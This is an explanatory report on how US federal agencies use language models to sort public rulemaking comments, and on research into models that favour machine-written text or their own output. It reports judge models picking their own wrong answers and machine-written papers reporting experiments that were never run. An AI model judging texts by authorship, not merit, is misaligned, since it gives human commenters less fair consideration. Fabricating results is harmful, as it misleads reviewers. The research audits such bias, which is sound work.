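# Self-preference and AI-to-AI bias when language models judge public comments and draft rules

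## How AI assistants came to read public comments and draft rules

US federal agencies make many of their regulations through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, and answers the significant ones in the final rule. Over the past few years agencies have started using language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help read those comments and, more recently, to help draft rules. Some commenters write with the same models. Experiments in other settings have found that models judging texts often favor machine-written ones more than their quality or human judgment warrants (AI-to-AI bias), and sometimes favor their own writing (self-preference). How much either preference could affect a rule depends on which judgments an agency leaves to a model.

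### From proposal to final rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute, sets out the steps for making a federal rule. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a docket, the public file for the proposal, comments, supporting documents and final rule. Anyone may comment before the deadline, usually through the website Regulations.gov. Staff read the comments, decide which points need a response, and sometimes change the rule because of them. The agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons and responses. Affected people and companies can challenge the rule in court. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges may invalidate a rule if the agency failed to respond to significant comments.

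Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* (2026) that the APA does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often informs the agency more than a thousand form letters do. Staff look for substantive comments, which offer facts, arguments or alternatives that the agency may have to answer, rather than bare statements of support or opposition. Suppose that 40,000 people send the same letter against a proposed limit on a solvent, and one small manufacturer writes that the agency's cost estimate leaves out the price of replacing sealed tanks. The 40,000 letters may raise only one point between them, and the agency takes a legal risk if nobody notices the manufacturer's separate point.

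Corcoran (2023), in a law review article on AI processing of comments, identifies four functions of the public comment process: accuracy, accountability and judicial review, democratic legitimacy, and "the right to be taken seriously". Corcoran argues that automated reading involves a trade-off between the practical functions and democratic legitimacy. A tool that favors a certain kind of prose could harm both, since it might overlook good arguments and give some members of the public less consideration.

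Agencies turned to software because of the volume of comments. Marcum and Paine count about 46,000 published rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The number of dockets did not grow to match; a few dockets drew very large, organized responses. Raab (2025) estimates that manual review takes about five minutes per comment in *CommentNEPA*, a presentation from a national laboratory that builds review tools. At that pace, 100,000 comments would take more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

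The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, read the APA as requiring agencies to consider every comment, but not as requiring a person to read each of many identical ones. Texifter, a vendor of comment-analysis software, quotes this reading from an early ACUS recommendation. The CDO Council (2021), which brings together the chief data officers of federal agencies, reported a pilot that used language-processing software to speed up comment analysis. The council's recommendations report describes the pilot's tools, which found duplicate and similar comments and grouped comments by topic. Software of that generation mostly measured how similar two texts were. The models agencies have adopted since can also write, and can answer almost any question staff ask about a comment.

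### A language model as a judge

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and it writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each partly at random. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, explains what this means for agency lawyers. The output is fluent and sounds confident whether or not it is accurate. Asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Models explain well-documented concepts well but do worse on specific facts unless the user supplies the relevant material. They also tend to give the answer that the wording of the request suggests.

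A user can turn a language model into a judge by changing only the request. The user supplies one or more texts and some criteria, then asks for a score, a ranking, a choice between two texts, or a label. A model used this way is called a judge model. It has no separate mechanism for measuring merit. It labels a comment "substantive" because that word is a likely continuation of the instructions and the comment. Anything in the comment's wording can therefore change the verdict, including features irrelevant to the criteria, such as length, headings or vocabulary.

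Kim and colleagues used models to judge real comments while preparing an experiment on summaries. They took 182 comments from an Interior Department docket and an EPA docket. Three models labeled each comment as substantive or not, the majority decided, and people verified the labels. Two models also rated the writing from 1 to 5 on content, organization, language use, vocabulary and mechanics, and human raters settled any scores that differed by two points or more. Majority voting reduces the effect of one model's errors, but it does not correct a bias that all the models share, as AI-to-AI bias would be if present.

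A tool that sets some comments aside as non-substantive is judging them, even if it is listed as something else in the agency's inventory. Agencies rarely describe their comment tools as judges, and speak instead of sorting, analysis or assistance.

### What the model decides at each step

Agencies run their reviews differently, and few use a model for the whole process. The steps below follow the usual order.

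A letter often raises several matters, so many reviews begin by dividing it into sections. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which develops comment tools for the Energy Department, calls this step "bracketing". It calls the material received "correspondence", and a "comment" is a section of it that expresses one distinct idea and needs an expert's attention. A model that brackets a letter decides where each idea begins and ends, and which passages contain nothing to review.

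Removing duplicates comes early too. Software can match identical letters without any judgment, but near-copies need a threshold. Kim and colleagues kept one letter from any group whose cosine similarity, a score for how closely two texts match once software has turned them into lists of numbers, exceeded 95%. Discarding the others assumes that the remaining differences do not matter. This step could remove a form letter to which a rancher has added two sentences about a particular well. EPA already posts only one sample letter and a total count for many mass mail campaigns, so a reader of the public docket may not be able to spot the loss.

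The label "substantive" probably matters most in the process, because a comment without it may get little further human attention. To assign it, the model has to judge whether the comment contains something the agency may have to answer, which requires some understanding of the proposal and the law. This is easy to confuse with judging presentation, even though a long comment with headings and citations may repeat the agency's own preamble and a plainly worded letter may contain the only new fact in a docket.

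Models next sort comments by theme, and sometimes by stance. According to Department of Energy slides, CommentNEPA, which PNNL built for reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), separates comments from letters and sorts them into bins that the agency can define in advance. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. A model's preferences about prose have less room to affect a topic label than a judgment of merit, though the model can still misread an awkwardly worded position.

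Ranking comments for human attention is a less visible use of AI. In *AI and Public Comment*, a talk based on 26 interviews about comment work at state and federal agencies, Erickson lists asking where to re-read among the current uses of chatbots. One interviewee used AI only as "an indexing tool", to find where in the letters a subject came up. Such requests lead the model to put some comments ahead of others, even if the reviewer never sees a ranked list. Staff time is fixed, so a comment that moves up takes attention from the ones below it. A small preference for machine-written prose would therefore matter more here than in a step where every comment can receive the same label.

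To write a summary, a model must select what to keep. Kim and colleagues consider preserving meaning the most important measure of a summary, because officials are less likely to see an argument that the summary drops or misrepresents. Tone also matters, because a summary can make a commenter sound friendlier to a proposal than the original letter did.

Some tools also draft the agency's responses. In March 2025, Horawalavithana (2025) presented CommentNEPA as a system to extract, cluster, summarize and respond to comments, with people evaluating and correcting the results. To draft a response, a model has to decide what the commenter claimed and whether the agency's reasons answer it. If the model states a weaker version of the objection, the response can look complete without addressing the actual one.

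The last step is revising the rule, where a model may compare versions of a provision or assess language that another model wrote. ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes SweetREX, a tool that recommends which existing rules to keep or delete.

Agencies that publicly describe their systems generally promise human review, but its value depends on which step the person reviews. Someone who checks only the summaries of comments that a tool marked substantive can catch a bad summary, but will never see the comments that the tool set aside earlier. Ascher writes that staff may also be unable to validate a model's reading of a large docket without reading the comments themselves.

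### The tools that agencies report

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses each year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the latest complete edition, which covers 2025, on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only about half, 1,818, were deployed or in a pilot. The rest include plans, so a tool in the inventory may not have been used on a live docket.

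Comment tools show the same spread. The Energy Department's PermitAI, a family of tools that includes CommentNEPA, is among the best documented. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reported that CommentNEPA was in beta testing at several agencies in August 2025, and in June 2026 PNNL (2026) still described PermitAI as a testbed. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, reviews the agency's 82 inventory items and calls practical adoption "much more aspirational than real".

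| Agency | Tool | What it does with comments | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Public Comment Analysis Tool (PCAT) | Classifies and organizes them | In the 2024 inventory; closed to outside researchers as of April 2026 | Kim and colleagues |
| Justice | Docketscope | Detects duplicate and computer-generated submissions, clusters by topic, identifies substantive arguments | Adopted by April 2026; closed to outside researchers | Kim and colleagues |
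| Energy | CommentNEPA, part of PermitAI | Separates comments from letters, sorts and summarizes them, supports responses | Part of a testbed, June 2026 | PNNL |
| EPA, Region 8 | Generative AI pilot | Summarizes comments and prepares draft responses | Pilot, 2025 inventory | National Law Review |
| EPA | Language-processing tool | Identifies "substantive material" | Pre-deployment, 2025 inventory | National Law Review |
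| Health and Human Services (CDC) | Generative AI tool | Judges support, opposition or neutrality | In use, August 2026 | Lee |
| Transportation | Agentic AI (software that carries out several steps by itself) | Categorizes comments and detects sentiment | In use, August 2026 | Lee |

EPA's public statements seem to differ on whether AI drafts responses to public comments. Its docket page, last updated in October 2025, says that EPA may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate the arguments in them, sort these by theme and summarize individual comments. The page says that humans draft the responses, but the Region 8 entry in EPA's 2025 inventory describes a pilot in which generative AI prepares draft responses. EPA may mean that staff write the final text, or the docket page may describe general practice, with the pilot as an exception. EPA does not class the pilot as high-impact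 because it says the output is not the "principal basis" for decisions. In reasoning this way, EPA focuses on the end of the process and gives little weight to what a summary may have filtered out before any decision was made.

The inventories miss some AI use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form, because listing every instance would not be feasible. If an analyst pastes forty letters into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the main themes, that use may therefore not get its own entry. Erickson's interviews suggest that staff have experimented with this. In October 2025, the National Student Legal Defense Network sued to learn how far the Education Department had used AI in rulemaking, after concluding that the department appeared to have used it to review and answer comments. The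 suit is described in Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking. ACUS has opened a study of how agencies process comments, including their use of "algorithmic tools". It is taking submissions until December 28, 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026).

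The federal approval process for cloud software would not detect a language model's preference for machine-written prose. Agencies typically use language models through services certified under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which covers security and reliability but, as Kim and colleagues note, does not assess fairness, accuracy or consistency. Erickson's list of the technical concerns that agency staff raised does not mention this preference either. It includes inaccuracy, lost nuance, inconsistent output, the time needed to check results and the difficulty of seeing what the tool had done.

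Those worries concern how well a model reads. The spread of AI among commenters adds another, that a model reading the docket may favor a comment written by a model over one from a person making the same points. Raab told environmental professionals in April 2025 that public use of generative AI was already increasing the volume of letters. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts*, see a possible benefit, since a model can help people without specialist knowledge understand a dense proposal and write an effective comment, though well-resourced groups may make better use of the same help. Kim and colleagues tested models available for federal use from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which also supply models to the public. One company's model may therefore write a comment and later help an agency read it.

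## Four kinds of preference and how to measure each

Suppose the owners of four small firms all object to the proposed solvent limit because the agency left out the cost of replacing sealed tanks. One owner writes without help, one uses Model A, one uses a smaller model from the same company, and one uses a rival company's model. The agency's comment tool also runs on Model A. Since all four letters make the same objection, it can't explain any difference in the tool's ratings. Researchers have used "self-preference" and "AI bias" loosely for several preferences that could explain a difference, and each would help different commenters.

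### Who gains from each preference

AI-to-AI bias would raise all three machine-written letters above the one that the owner wrote alone. It helps commenters who use a model, whichever model they choose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, call the result a "gate tax", meaning that people have to pay for a good model to avoid a disadvantage. If all models share this bias, the agency could not avoid it by changing vendors.

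An own-model premium would raise the letter from Model A above the rival's letter as well. It is the part of self-preference that remains after subtracting the text's appeal to every judge and this judge's general preference for machine text. Commenters who happened to use the agency's model would benefit, and an organized campaign that knew the vendor could choose its model to match.

Many reported figures for self-preference combine the shared taste with the premium. In simulated résumé screening, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that applicants who used the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Applicants who used a different model might have gained just as much. In the same experiments, GPT-4o showed a bias of over 80% against human-written résumés but no consistent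 preference for its own résumés over those of other models.

Family preference would help the owner who used the smaller model from Model A's company. It could affect more commenters than an own-model premium, because it covers all of the company's models.

A label effect is a change in a judge's rating caused by what it is told about the author when the text stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story elements on 7-point scales. On average, the models rated the same set 0.43 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model". The true source made no detectable difference.

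Labels can also bias judges against machine text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 models to choose between literary passages by a person and by GPT-4. Without labels, the models chose the GPT-4 passage 49.4% of the time. That fell to 29.8% with correct labels and rose to 64.1% when the researchers swapped the labels. Human readers shifted in the same direction, but the difference between correct and swapped labels was 14 points for them and 34 for the models.

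A filename can act as a label. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave three current models identical human-written documents under different filenames and asked for a score out of 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.28 points higher on average when the filename credited a rival company's model than when it credited nobody, while Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.18 points lower. The effect also varied by document. Sonnet scored a short exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower.

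Some commenters disclose that they used AI, and attachment filenames may also reveal it. A tool could therefore favor AI-written text when nothing identifies it as such, but penalize the same text when the commenter discloses the use of AI.

Favoring AI as a subject is different from each of these. Suppose two people write about a hospital rule without AI help, one recommending AI triage and the other more nurses. A judge that prefers the AI proposal is reacting to the recommendation, and researchers test this preference in separate experiments. Comparisons of machine and human prose need to hold the recommendation fixed, or they will mix reactions to the recommendation with reactions to the prose.

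### Separating the preferences with a matrix

Laurito and colleagues had five models write descriptions of products, research papers and films, and then had the same five models choose between each description and a human-written one. Every model thus judged its own text and everyone else's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used this arrangement to estimate the own-model premium. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that interest.) The model is:

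y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + error

- y_ij is the share of trials in which judge j picks the text of generator i, the model that wrote it, over a human's text.
- μ (mu) is the baseline share for the whole table.
- a_i is how much more, or less, generator i's text appeals to all the judges.
- b_j is how much more, or less, judge j leans toward machine text than the other judges do.
- [i = j] equals 1 when a judge reads its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ (gamma) applies only there. It is the own-model premium.
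- The error is whatever the other terms leave over.

AI-to-AI bias has no term of its own, so researchers find it by comparing the shares in the table with the share that people choose, or with another standard of the texts' merit.

Here is an invented example with three models:

| Generator | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.80** | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Model B | 0.68 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
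| Model C | 0.74 | 0.72 | **0.75** |

In a complete table like this one, γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others. The diagonal cells (0.80, 0.70 and 0.75) average 0.75 and the other six average 0.73, so γ is 0.02. Every judge picks machine text in at least 68% of trials, whichever model wrote it. If people picked it half the time, the shared leaning would be about 23 percentage points and the own-model premium 2. Żatuchin's estimate from the real data was also about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

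It would be easy to read the table wrongly. Judge A picks its own text 80% of the time and the other two models' texts 71% of the time on average, which looks like a self-preference of 9 points. But Judges B and C pick Model A's text 77% of the time. Most of the 9 points come from text that all three judges like, and only 3 are particular to Judge A. (The three judges lean toward machine text almost equally here. If they did not, that difference would have to come out too.)

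*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examines a measure of family preference distorted by the same mistake. Four families of models judged one another's answers, and no judge scored its own. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a preference of 7.6 points for their own family.

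Researchers can add a family term to the matrix model for cases where the judge and generator are different models from the same vendor. Without this term, any family preference raises the off-diagonal average and makes γ look smaller. Estimating the term requires several models per vendor. The data from Laurito and colleagues include only one same-vendor pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about family preference.

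An average γ may also not apply to any individual judge. Popov ran a second experiment on 90 machine-written texts, predicting each score from how strict the judge was and how well the generator's texts scored elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points above the prediction and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 above, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 below. An agency that uses one model therefore needs that model's figure rather than the average.

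To check whether γ could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' names in every possible way and counted how often the premium was at least as large as under the true names. Three models allow only six assignments, while five allow 120. In the invented table, the true assignment gives the largest γ of the six, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so a table with only three models cannot establish a premium, however many trials it includes.

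Even a reliable estimate of γ does not identify the cause of the preference. Żatuchin also reanalyzed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models read passages that answered a question. A model's own passage restated what that model already believed, so a preference for it could come entirely from agreement rather than from the prose. The same problem arises in dockets, because a model asked to write an objection may also choose the arguments. Two letters can be compared on prose alone only if they make the same points.

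### When a preference is warranted

The matrix does not measure quality, and a judge may pick machine text because the text is better. A preference is warranted to the extent that it matches a standard independent of the judge. For example, if a judge picks its own text in 60 of 100 pairs, and experts who don't know the authorship pick that text in 50, the excess, or unwarranted preference, is 10 percentage points. If the experts also picked it in 60, the excess would be zero, even though the judge still picked its own text in most pairs.

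*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) splits this excess into unearned credit and unrecognized merit. Suppose the experts prefer the judge's own text in 50 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks its own text in 45 of those 50 and in 15 of the other 50. The 15 are unearned credit, the 5 preferred texts it passes over are unrecognized merit, and the excess is 15 minus 5, or 10. The judge disagrees with the experts 20 times in all, so a small excess does not show that a judge is accurate.

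A judge can give its own answers unearned credit even if it has no preference for its own text as such. A model tends to write bad answers to questions it finds hard, and it may also be unable to tell good answers to those questions from bad ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore checked how often the judge voted for an equally wrong answer from another model. If the judge in the example picked those 28% of the time, against 30% for its own (15 in 50), only 2 percentage points would be specific to its own text. They applied this comparison to four earlier studies and attributed, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty.

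When a task has answers that can be checked, researchers can tell which answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When the largest Qwen model tested chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

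Scores need one more adjustment, because some judges are more lenient than others. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression that predicts a judge's score from its general leniency, a reference score from people, and separate bonuses for the judge's own text and for text from other models in its family. In their illustration, people score two texts 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the judge gives its own text 0.65 and the other 0.40, so the bonus for its own text is 0.25. Without the reference score, a judge that wrote worse texts and inflated their scores could look fair.

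### Whether human judgment is the right standard

Laurito and colleagues measure AI-to-AI bias as the difference between how often models choose machine text and how often people do. They reason that if a text's style carried real information about quality, people would respond to it too, so human preference gives a plausible upper limit on how much preference for machine text is warranted. Their human baseline was small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each type of text.

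The assumption can fail in either direction. People may also favor machine prose without good reason, in which case the gap understates the bias. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer model-rewritten scientific passages to the human originals, especially on clarity, though they preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. A model might also detect a real merit that a hurried or inexpert reader misses, and the gap would then overstate the bias.

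People also disagree with one another. Two specialists who labeled 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that their method assumes people and models have the same preferences for length and style, and that if this is wrong, a judge's preference for long answers could be mistaken for self-preference. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models, which is some reassurance, though those models could share a preference with the judge.

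Agencies have a better standard than preference for judging comments, because staff who know the proposal can read a letter and determine whether it is substantive. If two letters make the same points, a tool should mark them "substantive" equally often, even if most people would enjoy reading one more. Ranking is less straightforward because a clear letter saves staff time. A reviewer might let clarity raise a letter's rank slightly, but should decide by how much before seeing the results.

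### Why both orders are necessary

Many of these experiments show a judge two texts at once, and judges often have a position bias, a tendency to choose the text in one position regardless of content. Laurito and colleagues give an example of how this can hide a preference. A judge picks the first text 80% of the time because of its position and, in the remaining 20%, picks the machine text nine times in ten. If the machine text comes first in half the trials, the judge picks it 40% of the time through position and 18% through preference. The total of 58% looks like a mild preference.

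The same judge would pick the machine text 98% of the time if that text always came first, and 18% if it always came second. Showing every pair in both orders prevents errors of that size. Chen and colleagues then combine the two verdicts. If they agree, that verdict stands. If one is a tie, the other counts. If the judge picks a different text each time, the pair counts as a tie.

Judging each pair in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie cancels the effect of position but discards any real preference on the reversed pairs. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed, as did 78.8% of the Gemma judge's. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half its verdicts, so indecision alone cannot explain Gemma's rate. A result near 50% may therefore mean that a judge is neutral or that it mostly followed the order, and the reversal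 rate helps distinguish the two.

Position bias can work for or against the text shown first. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time across 27 runs, and removing the items where order decided the choice changed one cell of the matrix by 42 points. The comparison between a judge's own text and other models' texts hardly changed on average, though Żatuchin could check this in only four rows.

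Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges departed from an even split between first and second place. The departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times.

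*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly when the two texts are close in quality. Two letters that make the same points are very close in quality, so tests on comments are especially prone to this bias. Agency tools that label one comment at a time avoid its direct form. An analyst who pastes forty letters into a chatbot and asks which to read first may still encounter it, although these experiments measured only pairs.

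## Whether models prefer machine-written text to human text

Language models asked to choose between human and machine text usually pick the machine text more often than people do. The difference ranges from zero to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the kind of text and which model wrote it. The experiments used product listings, research papers, news summaries and stories rather than public comments. Researchers disagree about how much of the preference is bias and how much is a response to better writing.

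### Products, abstracts and films

The best-known experiment, by Laurito and colleagues, used 109 products from a shopping website, 100 research papers and 250 films. The human texts were the website's product listings, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the competing versions and then chose between the human and machine texts.

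The models worked from different material for products, papers and films. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features with no sales language, and each model wrote a description from that list and the product's title. For papers, each model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new one to a word limit, because without a limit the machine abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, each model received only the title and year and relied on what it had learned in training. Two summaries of one film could therefore mention different events, so the film results are weaker evidence about prose than the product and paper results.

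Laurito and colleagues asked the judges which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy, rather than which text was better written. In an early version of the experiment, they told the judge to choose a product even if the options were "more or less functionally identical". Both descriptions were of the same product, so a judge that kept recommending the one with the machine-written description was treating the writing as evidence about the product.

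The research assistants were given the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without being told who wrote each text. The table shows the share of choices that went to the machine text, with the five judge models averaged.

| Text | Written by | People | Judge models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
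| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People preferred human-written product listings to GPT-4's by nearly two to one, but the models picked GPT-4's almost nine times in ten. For abstracts, the models chose GPT-4's version 78% of the time and people chose it 61% of the time, leaving a gap of 17 percentage points that human preference doesn't explain. By this measure, the models showed no bias toward GPT-3.5's film summaries.

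The human comparison is the weak part of the experiment. Only six human assistants judged each type of text, and they were not shoppers or scientists choosing for themselves. In the early version of the experiment, people made 214 choices between human-written product descriptions and GPT-4's. They chose the human text 138 times, GPT-4's 59 times and neither 17 times. Sampling error on that many choices is a few percentage points, far too little to explain the 53-point gap. But six other people might have had different tastes, which matters more for abstracts and films, where the gaps are small.

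How undecided answers are counted matters there too. The early version included "no preference" answers in the human total but left invalid answers out of the models' total. If it had counted only choices between the two texts, humans' preference for GPT-4's abstracts would have been 65% instead of 60%. If the published figures need the same adjustment, it would noticeably shrink the gap between humans and models on abstracts but barely change the gap on products.

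### A taste that the models share

Żatuchin recalculated the results from the counts in the researchers' public files, which cover 21,828 valid choices. The five judges each picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time, so the 89% average did not come from one extreme judge among four neutral ones.

Żatuchin then used the matrix model to test whether judges favored their own text beyond this shared preference. The own-model premium was 0.013 for products, −0.010 for abstracts and 0.054 for films. The pooled premium was 0.019 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046). Shuffling the judges' names produced a premium at least that large in 17 of 120 arrangements (p = 0.14). The model that wrote a set of machine texts was also the judge that chose those texts most often in only 4 of the 15 sets.

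In Żatuchin's simulations, the pooled data would have revealed a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so the failure to find an effect is evidence against a premium that large, but it doesn't rule out one of 3 points or less. The film data gave the largest estimate (p = 0.07) but had only a 42% chance of revealing a 5-point premium, partly because GPT-3.5 gave no valid choice in more than a fifth of its film trials. In three runs of the same test, with GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's summaries, the machine-written text received 54%, 66% and 70% of the choices.

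Choices by the same judge about the same model's texts tend to go the same way, so they aren't independent evidence. Żatuchin also ran a more conventional analysis of the same data that treated them as independent, and the pooled own-model premium came out 3.9 standard errors above zero. The shares in the table varied about four times as much as independent choices would, so that analysis greatly overstated the certainty of the result. Highly significant self-preference results from a handful of models are worth checking for the same problem.

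The method did find a premium of 0.148 in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. However, agreement with the passage could account for the result, and models from the same family showed a preference of similar size.

Żatuchin's conclusion covers five models, all from 2024 or earlier, with one prompt per task and one machine text per item. Żatuchin also has a direct business interest in whether models share the same preferences, but the counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

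Within each of the three sets, the most and least appealing writing models were 18 to 26 points apart. GPT-4's texts did better with the judges than GPT-3.5's, and people also chose them slightly more often. If the same were true of public comments, a commenter with a better model would have an advantage over one with a weaker model.

### The exchange over what the result means

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter in the journal that published the experiment, Yu (2025) argued that the models may have reacted to regularities of style rather than to AI authorship, since nothing in the experiment identified the writers. Yu also suggested that human texts, especially by amateurs, might be less polished than machine texts with the same substance, in which case part of the preference would reflect quality. And if developers train models to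 write effectively, the models might also prefer effective writing. Yu therefore thought it unclear whether to correct the bias or give more people access to the writing tools.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that most of the human texts were not amateur work, because sellers often hire professionals to write listings and scientists take care over abstracts. They had included human judges because models might write more effectively, and in most comparisons the models still chose machine text more often than the human judges did. They accepted that the models may be responding to style, but said this would still be a fault, a "halo effect" in which a familiar writing style makes the product itself seem better. They agreed that the experiment needed larger and more varied groups of people.

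The reply is convincing on the product results. If GPT-4's listings had been more helpful to buyers, the assistants should have chosen them more than 36% of the time. The reply is less convincing on abstracts, where people also liked the machine versions and the estimate of the remaining gap is based on six readers.

Yu's point about amateurs applies more strongly to dockets than to the original experiment. Many commenters are not practiced writers, and a model may turn a confused letter into a clear one. If a tool then found the objection more easily, it would be responding to a real improvement. If it also rated the objection itself as more important, that would be a halo effect.

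### Choosing between summaries

A choice between two summaries of one document is closer to agency work. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, collected more than 94,000 such choices from nine small judge models. The summaries covered 562 articles from two standard collections, one of news stories and one of how-to guides. To keep length from affecting the choices, the researchers used human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100 words. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same.

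Fang and colleagues examined how the preference changed with overlap, meaning how much a machine summary shared words and short phrases with the human one. They measured overlap as the average of four standard scores, each from 0 to 1. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55, so they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

The judges rarely picked the human summary at any level of overlap. When the two summaries shared a lot of wording, the judges mostly chose based on the order in which the summaries appeared. As the overlap fell, every judge except the smallest chose the machine summary more often. The smallest was a version of Google's Gemma with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Larger judges preferred even this model's summaries to the human ones, and better writing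 is a less likely explanation for that preference because the model's ability is modest.

The experiment doesn't settle the question, because Fang and colleagues didn't have people choose between the same summaries. Low overlap can also mean that two summaries cover different points, and the machine summary may have covered better ones. The judges had at most about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models agencies can now buy. The result still matters for an agency that asks one model to compare a staff member's summary of a comment with another model's. The staff summary might lose because of its wording, and the risk would be greatest where the two summaries differed most.

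### Reviewing research papers

Reviewing a paper is more like reviewing a public comment than shopping is, because the reviewer has to judge the merit of an argument. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and 100 machine-written papers on the same topics. A DeepSeek model acted as the reviewers and scored each paper from 1 to 10. Its scores had predicted the real decision 74% of the time on a separate set of 100 human papers, half of them accepted and half rejected.

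The machine-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human-written papers 5.94. The passing score was 6, and 78% of the machine-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. In comparisons of papers on the same topic, the machine-written paper won 66% of the time, the human-written paper won 26%, and the rest were ties. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers. The machine-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run, because the system that wrote them predicted the results to save time.

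Human annotators disagreed with the model. Across 15 pairs, they judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the machine paper better in 33.3%. However, Li and colleagues had picked the pairs where the machine paper's lead was largest, so the result doesn't show how much people would disagree with the model on an average pair.

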